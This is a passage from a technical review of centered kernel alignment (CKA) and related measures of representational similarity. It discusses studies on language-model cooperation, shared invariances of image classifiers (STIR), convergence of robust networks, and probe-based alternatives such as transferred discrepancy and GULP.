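The strongest result in CKA's favor comes from an experiment on how language models interact. In *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction*, Potter, Eisape and colleagues (2026) paired 23 open-weight models with each other and with themselves, making 276 pairs, and had each pair play four cooperative games and do four creative tasks. Beforehand, they computed CKA between every layer of one model and every layer of the other, using the same 1,000 text passages, and averaged the results. Because this average includes comparisons between different layers, even a model paired with itself scores below 1. The highest score was 0.92, for Microsoft's Phi-4 with itself, and the lowest was 0.106, for two sizes of Google's Gemma 3.

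In one game, a model picks a secret word and gives a one-word hint, and its partner tries to guess the word. Correct guesses rose by about 66% from the least to the most similar pairs of models. A rise in CKA from 0 to 1 corresponded to about 35% more money in a game where players contribute to a shared pot, and about 30% more in a game where they divide a dollar and get nothing if they ask for too much. These effects were all statistically significant and held for other versions of CKA and for passages about mathematics or common misconceptions.

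When two models pooled ideas for a haiku and then wrote ten versions, pairs with higher CKA also produced fewer distinct poems, with about 3.4 fewer for a rise in CKA from 0 to 1. The quality of the writing showed no clear trend with CKA.

Potter and colleagues tried to rule out simpler explanations. Their regression accounted for differences in the models' skill at the games, and the results held when they controlled for differences in general knowledge. They also checked whether similar models did well just because they made the same moves. In the shared-pot and dollar games, CKA still predicted the outcome after they controlled for the gap between the players' choices, but the gap itself did not predict it.

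The exception was a game in which each player picks a number from 0 to 100 and tries to come close to two-thirds of the average. The best strategy is always to choose 0. CKA had only a small effect there, about 4.5%, which was no longer significant after the team controlled for the difference in choices.

CKA remained the strongest predictor of cooperation when Potter and colleagues also controlled for whether the models were identical, belonged to the same family, shared a tokenizer (the component that splits text into pieces) or differed in size. But the remaining effect was small, a rise in the outcome of about 0.06 standard deviations from the least to the most similar pair, based on the scaling described in the text. Some unmeasured factor, such as overlap in training data, could also explain both the similarity and the cooperation. Potter and colleagues regard CKA as a practical indicator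 of such hidden factors.

This is good evidence that CKA contains information about behavior that simple facts about two models do not. The outcome is how well the models do together, so the result doesn't show that similar models give the same answers. The association was strongest for the earliest third of the layers, so it may have more to do with how models process words than with how they reason.

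### From many networks to one pair

A rank correlation between CKA and accuracy differences can't show how much two networks with a given CKA score differ in accuracy, because it uses only the order of the values. Suppose three networks have CKA scores of 0.99, 0.98 and 0.97 with a reference network, and their accuracies differ from the reference's by 0, 20 and 40 points. The correlation is perfect, but a score of 0.97 goes with a 40-point gap. If the scores are instead 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5 and the gaps are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.1 points, the correlation is zero, but all the networks are about equally accurate.

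To interpret a CKA of 0.97, the engineer would need to know how widely behavior varies among pairs that score about 0.97. Even with the full data, moderate correlations are little help in predicting the behavior of one pair. If CKA and the accuracy gap followed a joint bell curve, a rank correlation of 0.46 would narrow the likely range of gaps for a single pair by only about 12%, while a rank correlation of 0.9 would narrow it by nearly 60%. Such correlations can help the engineer choose which of many networks to examine first, but they don't justify leaving any one network untested.

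Ding and colleagues compare every network with the best-performing one, because two weak networks can have equally low accuracy and still be very different from each other. Their procedure tests whether networks perform worse as they become less similar to the best one. It doesn't test whether any two similar networks behave alike.

Combining groups of networks can even change the sign of a correlation. In *Can Embedding Similarity Predict Cross-Lingual Transfer?*, Idris, Mitra and Eiselen (2026) trained multilingual models on a task in one African language and tested whether they did better in another when their representations of the two languages were more similar. Over 816 training runs, CKA's average correlation with success was 0.10, and it was significant in only two of nine combinations of model and task. They computed CKA with an unbiased estimator, so small-sample inflation does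 not explain the poor result. For four other similarity measures, the average correlations were between 0.34 and 0.41.

One of those four was the cosine gap, which is how much more similar a sentence is to its translation than to sentences in general. On the task of finding names in text, the gap's correlation with success ranged from 0.37 to 0.60 within each of three models, but was −0.18 when Idris and colleagues pooled the models. The model with the largest gaps was the worst at the task. An engineer would therefore choose the wrong training language by relying on the pooled correlation, or the wrong model by relying on the correlations within each model.

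### From many inputs to one

CKA gives one number for a whole set of inputs, so a correlation across networks cannot be used to determine whether two networks will agree on a particular question. In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) computed CKA separately for problems on which two models agreed and problems on which they disagreed, using 14 language models and 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and truthfulness. In the middle layers, the average score was 0.906 where two models gave the same answer and 0.951 where they gave different answers. It was highest, at 0.959, where both were wrong.

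If this held generally, a high score on a group of problems would be a weak sign of disagreement. But the groups differ in size, and small samples inflate ordinary CKA more, which could explain part of the difference. Usama and Chang also compared two groups of similar size and found higher scores on problems that most models failed (0.897) than on those that most solved (0.830). This pattern depends on the mix of problems, because it reversed on the mathematics problems alone, where the hard ones scored 0.76 and the easy ones 0.89. Usama and Chang suggest that arithmetic has few correct methods, so models that succeed have to work alike, but they note that they proposed this explanation after seeing the result and that it needs a separate test.

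## High CKA with different predictions and different robustness

Nanda, Speicher and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Representational Robustness of Neural Networks Through Shared Invariances*, changed images in ways that left one network's representation untouched, then tested how a second network responded. Correlations across many networks don't show this response. In one pair with a CKA score of 0.967, the two networks gave different labels to between 48% and 65% of the changed images.

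### Images that one network represents alike

A CIFAR-10 photograph consists of 3,072 numbers, and the last hidden layer of a ResNet-18 has 512 neurons. Many different images must therefore end up with almost the same representation. Nanda and colleagues call them identically represented inputs. For a network m₁ and a photograph x, another image x′ counts as one if

    ‖m₁(x′) − m₁(x)‖ / ‖m₁(x)‖ ≤ δ

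where m₁(x) is the network's row of activations for x and δ is a small tolerance. Exact equality is hard to reach in practice. The team generated the images like this:

1. Start with an image x′ in which every pixel is random.
2. Run x′ and x through m₁ and measure the distance between their representations.
3. Change the pixels of x′ slightly in the direction that reduces this distance. This is ordinary gradient descent, except that it adjusts the image while the network's weights stay fixed.
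4. Repeat until the two representations nearly match.

This procedure does not optimize x′ to look like x, so x′ need not include features of the photograph that have no effect on m₁'s representation.

With a batch of photographs X and the matching generated images X′, the team then turned to a second network, m₂, and computed

    STIR(m₂ | m₁) = CKA(m₂(X), m₂(X′))

averaged over several generated batches. STIR stands for "similarity through inverted representations". Both matrices in it come from m₂, so it measures whether the second network also represents the generated images like the photographs. A value near 1 means that changes which leave m₁'s representation alone mostly leave m₂'s alone too. Swapping the networks can give a different value.

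There is also a worst-case version. It changes step 3 so that the image keeps its representation in m₁ while moving as far as possible in m₂:

    minimize ‖m₁(x′) − m₁(x)‖ − ‖m₂(x′) − m₂(x)‖

Nanda and colleagues applied both versions to the last hidden layer of ResNet-18s trained on CIFAR-10. They computed the scores on 1,000 training images and averaged them over five runs. The networks in each pair started from different random weights. Some had standard training, and others had adversarial training, in which an algorithm alters each training image, within a fixed limit, to cause a mistake, and the network is trained on the altered image.

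| | Two standard networks | Two adversarially trained networks | One of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| CKA on photographs | 0.967 | 0.937 | 0.536 |
| STIR, in each direction | 0.605 and 0.562 | 0.934 and 0.939 | 0.405 and 0.509 |
| Worst-case STIR | 0.085 and 0.064 | 0.096 and 0.078 | 0.054 and 0.070 |
| Agreement rate on generated images | 52.1% and 34.7% | 89.1% and 90.1% | 14.0% and 55.5% |

In the last column, the first value is for images generated from the standard network and the second is for images generated from the adversarially trained one.

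The two standard networks have a slightly higher CKA score than the two adversarially trained ones but a much lower STIR score. Their predictions fit the STIR score better. Standard networks of this kind were about 95% accurate on test images, so any two of them must agree on at least 90% of those images. On the generated images, agreement fell to 52% when one network was used to generate them and 35% when the other was, even though the generating network represented them almost exactly as it represented photographs.

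In the mixed pair, agreement depended on which network the images came from. When they came from the standard network, the adversarially trained one gave the same label only 14% of the time, little better than guessing among ten classes. The two networks agreed on more than half of the images that came from the adversarially trained one. CKA gives the same score whichever network comes first, so it cannot capture this difference.

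As a check, the team measured how far they had to alter a photograph before its representation moved a long way in one network and hardly at all in the other. The average distance in pixel values was about 8.6 for the standard pair and between 16 and 17 for the adversarially trained pair, so the pair with the higher STIR needed the larger change. The check doesn't work for the mixed pair, where the direction with the higher STIR needed a change of only 7.4 and the other direction needed 19.3. A likely reason is that it takes a large change to move the representation in an adversarially trained network, whatever the other network responds to.

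STIR is a CKA score, so it is unaffected by any shift common to all the generated images, even one that changes the head's predictions. The agreement rates are therefore important evidence. Even at a STIR of 0.93, the networks disagreed on about a tenth of the images.

Worst-case STIR was below 0.1 for every pair, including the pair of adversarially trained networks. Nanda and colleagues set it aside because it was too pessimistic to distinguish one pair from another. The low values are still informative for someone worried about attacks, because an attacker who can run both networks can carry out the same search.

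### Similar representations with different robustness

Networks with fairly high CKA can also differ in robustness. Nanda and colleagues compared a network trained against strong attacks, which altered each image in ten steps, with one trained against weaker one-step attacks. The first was more accurate on attacked images (51.5% versus 34.6%) but less accurate on unaltered images (80.4% versus 87.2%). CKA between them was 0.89, not far below the 0.937 between two networks both trained against strong attacks.

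STIR was high here too, at 0.93 for images generated from the more robust network and 0.86 for images generated from the less robust one. It showed which network was more robust, but would not have revealed the 17-point gap by itself. Changes that do not affect a more robust network should mostly not affect other networks either, so STIR should be higher when the images come from the more robust network. The team found this order in all three pairs it tested with different levels of robustness.

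Similarly robust networks did not always share invariances either. Three methods of adversarial training produced ResNet-18s with similar accuracy on clean and attacked images, but STIR between networks trained by different methods was often only about 0.5. Two networks trained by the same method scored above 0.9, so random starting weights do not explain the gap. STIR between methods was much higher for VGG-16 networks, so the result also depends on the architecture.

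In standard networks that differed only in their random initialization, STIR was high in the early layers and fell toward the output, whereas in adversarially trained networks it stayed high throughout. Kornblith and colleagues had found that corresponding layers of standard networks with different initializations are similar on ordinary images. Both findings can be true because the first concerns how a layer arrives at its representation of an image, while the second concerns only the representation itself.

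The team also wanted to monitor updates to a deployed model. To simulate these updates, they trained a ResNet-18 on 5,000 images, then on 10,000, and so on up to 45,000. STIR between successive versions rose and then leveled off. They suggest that regulators may need to know whether an update preserves a model's invariances, and that developers of safety-critical systems could train a new version to preserve them.

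### Why ordinary images cannot settle the matter

Nanda and colleagues argue that no measure that only records activations can detect this kind of difference. Calling a network invariant to a feature means that its representation would stay the same if someone changed that feature. This is a claim about an intervention, and a central result in the study of causation is that observations alone cannot determine an intervention's effect. Ordinary CKA is computed from activations on a fixed set of images, without changing any image to test how the activations respond.

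Haydn Jones, Jacob Springer and colleagues independently arrived at nearly the same method in *If you've trained one you've trained them all* (2022). *A Better Metric of Neural Network Similarity* (Jones, 2022) uses two imaginary networks to explain the problem. One has a neuron that responds to cats' ears, and the other has a neuron that responds to cats' tails. Most photographs that show a cat's ears also show its tail, so the two neurons' activations are highly correlated. When each representation has a single neuron, CKA is the square of the correlation. If the correlation is 0.95, CKA is 0.90, even though the networks rely on different parts of the animal.

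The remedy is to separate features that normally occur together. Adjusting the pixels of a toucan picture until the tail network represents it as it would a cat produces, in the idealized case, a toucan with a cat's tail. This picture activates the tail neuron but not the ear neuron, and over many such pictures the correlation between the two disappears.

This argument applies to the choice of inputs, not the CKA formula, which both teams kept. A large enough collection of photographs might include some cats with hidden tails, but too few to lower the CKA score much. Researchers can make this rare combination common by constructing the images.

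Jones describes his team's measure as the same as STIR, but the two make different comparisons. STIR compares one network's representations of the photographs with its representations of the generated images, while Jones and colleagues compare two networks' representations of the generated images. Suppose the second network shares every invariance of the first, but their CKA on photographs is only 0.67. STIR would then be close to 1, while the team's measure would still be about 0.67. A low score on the team's measure can therefore reflect different invariances, a different arrangement of the same information, or both.

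Across nine architectures trained on ImageNet, Jones and colleagues report an average CKA of 0.67 on ordinary images and much lower values on generated ones. They also found that an architecture became more similar to all the others as its robustness increased. They propose the modified universality hypothesis, which holds that networks under a strong enough robustness constraint converge on much the same features whatever their design. They suggest that studying a single robust network could then give insight into all the others.

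### A retest of the claim that robust networks converge

If robust networks converge, they should also make similar predictions. Klabunde and colleagues tested this in 2025. They trained or downloaded convolutional networks at up to five levels of robustness, set by the largest change that attacks could make to a training image. At each level, they compared the last hidden layers of every pair of networks trained on the same data. They used four similarity measures: CKA, a Procrustes score, the overlap between each input's ten nearest neighbors in the two networks, and a comparison of the overall shape, or topology, of the two networks' representations.

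On ImageNet with its usual 1,000 classes, representations became more similar as robustness increased, according to all four measures. This confirms the original finding and makes it unlikely that CKA alone produced it, though some measures gave lower similarity values than earlier reports. But the networks' agreement rate on ordinary images fell. The probabilities they assigned across all classes didn't converge either, and the similarity of those probabilities varied more between pairs of networks at higher robustness.

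Agreement falls partly because adversarial training reduces accuracy on ordinary images, and less accurate networks have more opportunities to disagree. A standard ResNet-50 was 75.8% accurate and a wider version 77.0%. If their mistakes were independent, both would be right on about 58% of images. At the highest level of robustness, the accuracies were 62.8% and 66.9%, which gives 42% under the same assumption. Some drop is therefore expected even if the networks have not become less alike in any other way.

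Despite its lower accuracy, however, this robust pair could still have agreed on up to 95.9% of images. Klabunde and colleagues found that agreement between robust networks was far below such limits. They also note that agreement rose when measured relative to the range between its lowest and highest possible values, though they consider the lowest value unrealistic. The results are good evidence against the claim that robust networks converge on the same predictions, but weaker evidence that robustness itself makes predictions differ.

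The trend in representations also depended on the data:

| Training data | Architectures | Similarity on ordinary images as robustness rises | Similarity on generated images |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 1,000 classes | 7 | Rises by all four measures | Rises |
| ImageNet, 100 classes | 4 | High, but only nearest-neighbor overlap is significantly related to robustness | Rises |
| CIFAR-10 | 7 | Lower, and only nearest-neighbor overlap is significantly related to robustness | Rises |

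The generated images come from the procedure that Jones and colleagues used. On these images, more robust networks had more similar representations and predictions, although clear differences remained. Robust networks therefore seem to depend on more similar features, even though their predictions on ordinary photographs differ.

The CIFAR-10 result may partly reflect uneven training. At the highest level of robustness, accuracy ranged from 57.5% to 86.1% across architectures. Networks that differ so much in how well they learned the task would probably have different representations even if the hypothesis were true for well-trained networks. Uneven training explains the result on the 100-class version of ImageNet less well, because accuracies at the highest level were all between 66% and 77%, but that experiment included only four architectures.

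### More similar where the networks disagree

One possible explanation is that two robust networks represent most images alike and disagree only on those they represent differently. A single similarity score for all images might hide this, so Klabunde and colleagues compared the most robust ImageNet networks in pairs, calculating similarity separately for images on which the two networks agreed and images on which they disagreed.

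CKA, Procrustes and topology scores were all higher for the images on which the networks disagreed. Only nearest-neighbor overlap was lower, and the typical overlap differed by less than one neighbor out of ten.

The two groups of images are not the same size, which could account for some of this difference, as it could for Usama and Chang's similar finding on language models. But even if sample size accounted for all of it, the result would still contradict the simple explanation, which predicts clearly lower similarity where the networks disagree.

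Two networks can have high CKA and still predict different labels for some images. They are likely to disagree on images close to the boundary between two classes, such as two similar breeds of dog, where a tiny difference in the representation, or in where the head places the boundary, is enough to change the label. Differences that small hardly affect CKA, because it depends on the whole arrangement of the images.

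### Replacing the heads

If the representations are so similar, the disagreement may come from the final classification layers, or heads. Klabunde and colleagues replaced the heads of the most robust ImageNet networks and trained the new ones for 30 passes through the standard training images, keeping the rest of each network fixed. The networks became less accurate and lost some of their robustness. Their predictions agreed more than those of the original robust networks, and even more than those of standard networks, although lower accuracy would normally reduce agreement. The exceptions were pairs that included ResNet-18, whose new head performed poorly.

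Much of the disagreement therefore comes from the heads. If it had come from information that one representation had and another lacked, new heads would have disagreed as well. Klabunde and colleagues suggest that layers converge in order, starting near the input. A head's input would then stop changing only late in training, leaving the head too little time to converge on the same solution as other heads.

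Some of the gain in agreement may come from the change in how the heads were trained rather than from giving them more time. The original heads learned from attacked images, while the new ones learned from standard images in a simpler setup. The loss of robustness suggests that the two kinds of head learned different rules. Training new heads on attacked images, with the representations fixed, would separate the two explanations.

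Under either explanation, two networks can have similar representations by four different measures and still disagree more in their predictions than networks with less similar representations do.

### How far the objections go

Defenders of CKA can rightly reply that it measures representations, so a difference between heads isn't a failure of the measure. The retrained heads support this, since the representations turned out to be about as interchangeable as the scores suggested. This is a good defense of CKA for someone who plans to train a new head on the representation. But a high score at a hidden layer doesn't establish what the finished network will output, so it doesn't justify skipping tests on a model because its hidden layers resemble those of a tested one.

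It also doesn't account for the result of Nanda and colleagues. STIR compares representations at the last hidden layer and doesn't involve the head, so the low STIR values between standard networks show a difference in the representations themselves. That difference appears only on images outside the sample, so CKA didn't detect it.

Another objection is that a camera will never produce most of those images, so disagreement on them may be weak evidence about ordinary use. This is a serious objection for standard networks. Klabunde and colleagues started from a photograph of another class instead of random pixels, and the images they generated from standard networks looked almost identical to that photograph. A person still sees the starting object in such an image, while the network represents it as something else. On real test images, the standard networks in Nanda and colleagues' experiment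 must have agreed at least 90% of the time, so the high CKA score was not misleading there.

Someone who raises this objection accepts that a high CKA score covers only inputs like those in the sample, but robustness is by definition about other inputs, including ones an attacker has designed. Also, if the images were simply meaningless, adversarially trained networks should have disagreed on images made by the same procedure, yet they agreed on about 90% of them. However, images generated from robust networks contained recognizable parts of the target, such as the fins and texture of a fish, so the procedure produces less artificial inputs for those networks.

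Neither experiment tested networks with CKA above 0.95 on images with natural changes, such as different lighting or an unusual background. Such a test would provide the strongest evidence.

### Tests on language models

The method does not transfer directly to text, because words and letters can't change by tiny amounts as pixels can, and following the gradient would lead to strings that are not sentences. Rawal and Toneva (2023), in *Perturbed examples reveal invariances shared by language models*, therefore restricted the changes to kinds that people understand. A search program replaces words with synonyms or swaps letters in the middle of a word, choosing the changes that alter the first model's output probabilities least. The main score is the share of changed sentences for which the second model also keeps its original label.

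This score can be high even when the models always disagree. For example, a model that moderates a general social network and one that moderates a children's site may give the same sentence opposite labels, yet neither label may change when "killer" is replaced with "slayer".

Rawal and Toneva compared BERT with DistilBERT, a smaller model trained to imitate it, on judging whether film reviews were positive. BERT was 93% accurate and DistilBERT 89.5%. When the search changed reviews without changing BERT's output, DistilBERT mostly kept its label if the changes were synonyms, but did so much less often if they were typing errors. The small gap in accuracy therefore didn't show the larger difference in how the models handled typing errors.

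Agreement and shared invariance also differed in the comparison between model sizes. When the smallest BERT model was the reference, models close to it in size agreed with it most on the changed sentences, but larger models were more likely to keep their own labels. When the largest was the reference, smaller models agreed with it less and were less likely to keep their own labels. These tests show that language models with similar accuracy can have different invariances, but they don't show that models with high CKA can, because they didn't measure CKA.

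*Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models* (2026) applies the same reasoning to similarity scores by altering the text and measuring how the similarity changes. A high score on intact sentences doesn't show whether two models represent them alike because they respond to the same words or because they respond to what the words mean together.

The closest parallel to the result on retrained heads comes from Usama and Chang. For each language model, they found the first layer at which a probe could predict better than chance whether the model would answer correctly. The average CKA between models was 0.875 up to that layer and 0.274 after it. This drop would fit the idea that models encode a question similarly and then process it differently. But the paper also reports an average CKA of 0.917 for deep layers in another comparison, which is hard to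 reconcile with that drop. The result may depend heavily on how one groups the layers.

They also tested whether information shared between models affects the answers. A probe trained on one model to predict whether its answer would be correct was 66% accurate on other models, compared with 62.9% for always guessing the more common outcome. Removing the directions the probe used changed only 1.5% of a model's answers, or 5.5% in a second test with more problems. Because the probe was only slightly more accurate than guessing, it may not have found the right directions, so these small changes are weak evidence that the models do not use the shared information.

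In the same study, average CKA was higher between models with random weights (0.864) than between trained ones (0.612). Untrained models can't answer the questions, so two language models can have a CKA of 0.86 even if neither has learned anything. The study used plain CKA, so differences in effective dimension could explain part of the gap.

*From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) reports the reverse case, in which training lowered CKA between language models while their outputs stayed very similar. The evidence came from the gradients of the prediction task, which show how to change each layer's activations to predict the next word better. CKA between the two models' gradients stayed high while CKA between their representations fell. In image classifiers, the training changed both. The study concludes that measuring a change in function requires looking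 at the outputs.

Differences measured by CKA can also track differences in behavior. *The System Prompt Illusion* (2026) gave 17 language models 20 sets of opening instructions and used CKA to measure how deep into each model the instructions changed the representations. Models with deeper changes also varied more in the wording of their answers, with a rank correlation of 0.76. Leaving out instructions about format, which change the wording directly, reduced the correlation to 0.65. Procrustes gave almost the same results as CKA.

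This link between CKA and output is much closer than those found in most comparisons between networks. One reason may be that the study compares each model with itself, so differences between heads cannot weaken the link.

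## Comparing networks by what probes can read

Unlike CKA, probing compares networks on a specific task. An engineer who needs two networks to tell cats from dogs can train a probe for that task on each network's representations and compare the probes' accuracy.

### Accuracy, agreement and transfer

Researchers make this comparison in three ways:

- Accuracy: train a probe on each network and compare how often the two probes are right.
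- Agreement: train a probe on each network and compare their predictions input by input.
- Transfer: train a probe on one network and apply it unchanged to the other network's activations, sometimes after an alignment map has translated them into the first network's terms.

Two networks can pass the accuracy test but fail the transfer test. This can happen with the four photographs if network 2 has the same two neurons as network 1 in the opposite order.

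| Input | Network 1 | Network 2 | Network 1's probe applied to network 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat indoors | (2, 1) | (1, 2) | cat |
| Cat outdoors | (2, −1) | (−1, 2) | dog |
| Dog indoors | (−2, 1) | (1, −2) | cat |
| Dog outdoors | (−2, −1) | (−1, −2) | dog |

The probe trained on network 1 predicts "cat" when the first neuron is positive, while the probe trained on network 2 uses the second neuron. Both probes are always right, so comparing their accuracy or their agreement shows no difference between the networks. But network 1's probe gets half the animals wrong when applied to network 2, because the first neuron there encodes the setting. CKA between the networks is still 1 because it ignores the order of the neurons.

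This failure shows that both networks hold the information, but in different places. Probes usually fail this way between networks from separate training runs, because nothing in training makes the networks' neurons line up. The failure matters more when the second network is a modified copy of the first and someone relies on an old probe to monitor it. An alignment map that swaps the neurons back makes the probe work again.

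Equal accuracy is the weakest evidence of similarity, because the two probes may fail on different inputs. If the probes agree, both representations support the same answers on the inputs tested. Klabunde and colleagues in effect tested agreement when they trained new classifiers on robust networks.

### Disagreement on a chosen task

Feng, Zhai and colleagues turned the agreement test into a measure in *Transferred Discrepancy* (2020). For each task, they train a new head on each of the two representations and compute the average difference between the heads' predictions. In classification, this is the share of test inputs that the heads classify differently. For a set of tasks, the transferred discrepancy is the largest of these values.

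The experiment used ResNet-32 networks trained on CIFAR-10 with the ten classes merged into either five groups or two. New heads trained on all ten classes then replaced the original heads. The table gives averages over ten repeats.

| What the two networks had learned | CKA | New heads disagree on the ten classes |
|---|---|---|
| Two groups; two groups | 0.96 | 37.5% |
| Five groups; five groups | 0.92 | 21.4% |
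| Ten classes; five groups | 0.70 | 21.6% |
| Five groups; two groups | 0.55 | 49.4% |
| Ten classes; two groups | 0.47 | 49.6% |
| Ten classes; house numbers | 0.03 | 80.0% |

CKA easily distinguishes the network trained on house numbers. It is a poor guide near the top of the scale, since the pair with the highest score disagrees much more than the pair at 0.70. The highest-scoring pair's disagreement rises from 1.6% on the two groups the networks had learned to 26.3% on the five groups and 37.5% on the ten classes, while its CKA stays at 0.96. This is probably because the two-group distinction accounts for most of the variance, so the details that separate the ten classes lie in low-variance directions that barely affect CKA.

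Some of the disagreement may come from weak probes, since training a network on two groups does little to make it keep ten classes apart. A five-group network reached about 80% accuracy on the ten classes. Two probes with that accuracy and independent mistakes would disagree on at least 32% of images. The probes for the five-group networks disagreed on 21.4%, so these networks had more in common than their accuracy alone implies. Feng and colleagues don't give the same accuracy figure for the two-group networks, which makes the most striking row harder to interpret.

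The measure also changed with the training method. With two five-group networks, adversarial training reduced disagreement on the ten classes from 21.5% to 18.2%. Training without the usual random flips and crops of the images raised it to 28.1%.

For linear regression, one can calculate the discrepancy without training anything. Let P_X = X(XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀ, the matrix that turns a column of labels z into the best linear predictions from X. Then

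    discrepancy = ‖(P_X − P_Y) z‖² / n

where n is the number of inputs. Stretching or mixing the neurons of X by any invertible map leaves P_X the same. The stretched version of the photographs, which had a CKA of only 0.47 with the original, therefore has a discrepancy of zero on every task. Deleting the 57th direction from the 100-direction layer does the opposite. CKA stays at 0.99995, but on the task of reading that direction the discrepancy equals the whole variance of the labels.

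Feng and colleagues also prove that the average discrepancy over all tasks built linearly from the two representations is 2p/(p + 2) × (1 − R²), where p is the number of neurons in each representation and R² is the mean squared canonical correlation. If 99 of 100 canonical correlations are 1 and the last is 0, the average discrepancy is about 0.02, but the worst task has a discrepancy of 2.

### A bound over all linear tasks

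Someone who uses transferred discrepancy has to choose the tasks. Boix-Adserà, Lawrence and colleagues (2022), in *GULP*, proposed a distance that covers a whole class of them. (The name stands for "GULP is Uniform Linear Probing".) The definition has four steps:

1. Center both representations and scale each to a total variance of 1.
2. Choose a target, meaning one number for each input, with a mean square of at most 1.
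3. Fit a linear probe to the target on each representation by ridge regression, which minimizes the squared error plus κ times the sum of the squared weights.
4. Find the root-mean-square difference between the two probes' predictions, and take the largest value over all possible targets.

The GULP distance has a formula, so there is no need to search through the targets. If C is the covariance matrix of X and K_X = X(C + κI)⁻¹Xᵀ/n, with K_Y defined in the same way, the paper gives the distance as ‖K_X − K_Y‖_F. The derivation in effect lets the worst target differ from one input to the next, so the formula gives an upper bound on the largest difference between the probes' predictions, and usually not its exact value. A small GULP distance still guarantees that the two probes make similar predictions for every target in the class.

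How much this guarantee is worth depends on the penalty κ. Compare the 100-direction layer with the copy that keeps only its one large direction, a pair with a CKA of 0.995:

| Penalty κ | Difference when the target is one deleted direction | GULP distance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.98 | 9.8 |
| 0.01 | 0.33 | 3.3 |
| 1 | 0.005 | 0.17 |

With a tiny penalty, the probe on the full layer reads the deleted direction almost perfectly, while the probe on the copy predicts zero. With κ = 1, the penalty also stops the full-layer probe from reading that direction, so the two probes agree because both fail. The formula can also be loose, since no single target produces a difference above 0.98 in the first row or 0.33 in the second.

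In the experiments, GULP with κ = 1 gave results much like CKA's. A small κ makes the distance more sensitive to directions in which the representations vary little, but harder to estimate. The paper's bound on the sampling error of the squared distance grows as 1/κ³, but in practice, with at least 2,000 images, two independent estimates differed by less than 2% on average.

Boix-Adserà and colleagues tested the GULP distance on 37 pretrained ImageNet models. They gave 5,000 images random numbers as labels, fitted a ridge probe on each model, and compared the probes' predictions on 3,000 other images. For each penalty they tried, GULP with the same penalty had the highest rank correlation with the differences in predictions, ahead of CKA and two forms of canonical correlation. This is a fair check of the mathematics, but GULP had the advantage of using the probes' penalty, and random labels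 are unlike most tasks people care about. In a preliminary test with logistic regression, a standard way to train a classifier, GULP no longer predicted how the probes would perform. This is a serious limit because most probes in use are classifiers.

### CKA as an average over tasks

CKA itself turns out to be a comparison of probes. In *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information*, Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams consider a linear readout w that maximizes

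    zᵀXw / M − ½ wᵀGw

for M inputs with labels z. The first term rewards outputs that line up with the labels, and the matrix G sets the cost of the weights. If G = aC + bI, then a penalizes strong outputs and b penalizes large weights. For each network they find the best readout, and they measure agreement by the inner product of the two networks' outputs. Finally, they average over labels that are random, uncorrelated between inputs and equal in variance.

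With a = 0, the normalized average equals linear CKA. With a = 1 and b = 0, it is the mean squared canonical correlation. Setting a = 1 and b = κ gives the same probes as GULP, and the average squared distance between their outputs is the squared GULP distance. This quantity therefore bounds the worst case over tasks and is also, up to a factor for the number of inputs, an average over random tasks.

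When a = 0, each network's output is its Gram matrix multiplied by the labels, up to a constant. If the photographs' labels are +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, multiplying them by the Gram matrix of X scales them by 16. If the labels mark indoors and outdoors instead, the factor is only 4. In the copy without the second neuron, the first factor is still 16, but the second is 0.

The animal task therefore contributes 16 × 16 = 256 to the numerator of CKA, and the setting task contributes 4 × 0 = 0. Dividing by the norms gives 0.97, as before. The networks agree fully on the animal task and not at all on the setting task, but this disagreement barely lowers CKA because the setting task would have contributed only 16 even if both networks had kept the setting. The average can be high even when the networks differ greatly on one task of interest, if that task depends on directions of low variance.

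Averaging over random labels further weakens the connection with real tasks. Most random assignments of numbers to 10,000 images are meaningless, and the average gives a label like "contains a pedestrian" no more weight than a meaningless one.

Harvey and colleagues also show how to find the single tasks with the best and worst agreement. If K_X and K_Y are now the matrices that map labels to the probe outputs for the two networks, the agreement on these tasks is given by the largest and smallest eigenvalues of ½(K_X K_Y + K_Y K_X). The worst case is of little use without restricting the tasks. With 10,000 inputs and two layers of 512 neurons, there are always labels that probes can't decode from either network, so the smallest eigenvalue is never above zero. They suggest fixed sets of tasks for later work, which again raises the problem of how to choose them.

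### Which scores follow the probes' predictions

Bo, Soni and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Representational Similarity Measures from the Lens of Functional Correspondence*, asked which similarity measures best reflect how closely probe predictions agree across networks. They compared 19 vision models on 20 datasets, some with altered ImageNet images and others with new tasks, such as recognizing faces or flowers. For each dataset, they trained a linear probe on every model, mainly on the layer before the output. They then compared the probes' class scores, their patterns of confusion between classes and which images each probe classified correctly.

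| Similarity measure | Average correlation with similarity of predictions |
|---|---|
| Procrustes | 0.70 |
| Linear CKA | 0.66 |
| Representational similarity analysis (rank correlation of the two tables of distances between inputs) | 0.53 |
| Linear predictivity (ridge regression from one network's activations to the other's) | 0.30 |
| Canonical correlation | 0.22 |

This is much better than CKA's near-zero average correlation with disagreement between image networks on the ReSi benchmark. The choice of models probably explains most of the gap. In ReSi, the networks being compared differed only in their random seeds, while Bo and colleagues mixed architectures and included untrained versions of four of them. An untrained network predicts very differently from a trained one, so a measure can get a high correlation largely by distinguishing trained networks from untrained ones.

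Their other results fit this explanation. Procrustes separated trained from untrained models by 3.73 standard deviations on average, while canonical correlation and linear predictivity separated them by less than 0.6. The predictions also separated trained from untrained models clearly but distinguished architectures poorly. Bo and colleagues say they did not examine finer differences, such as those between random starting weights. These finer differences are closer to what an engineer faces when comparing two versions of a working model.

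### Information that a network holds but does not use

In all of these studies, "behavior" or "performance" refers to that of a new probe. The network's own head may use less information than the probe does. In the photograph example, deleting the second neuron ruins a probe that reads the setting but doesn't change the outputs of a cat-or-dog head.

Hayne, Jung and Carter (2024), in *Does Representation Similarity Capture Function Similarity?*, applied this kind of damage systematically. They removed groups of neurons and recorded the change in what a linear decoder could read from the layer and the change in the network's own performance. They tested how well similarity measures tracked each change. Every measure was more sensitive to changes in what the decoder could read than to changes in the network's performance. Procrustes and CKA did better on average than regularized forms of canonical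 correlation, but their advantage was smaller for tracking performance.

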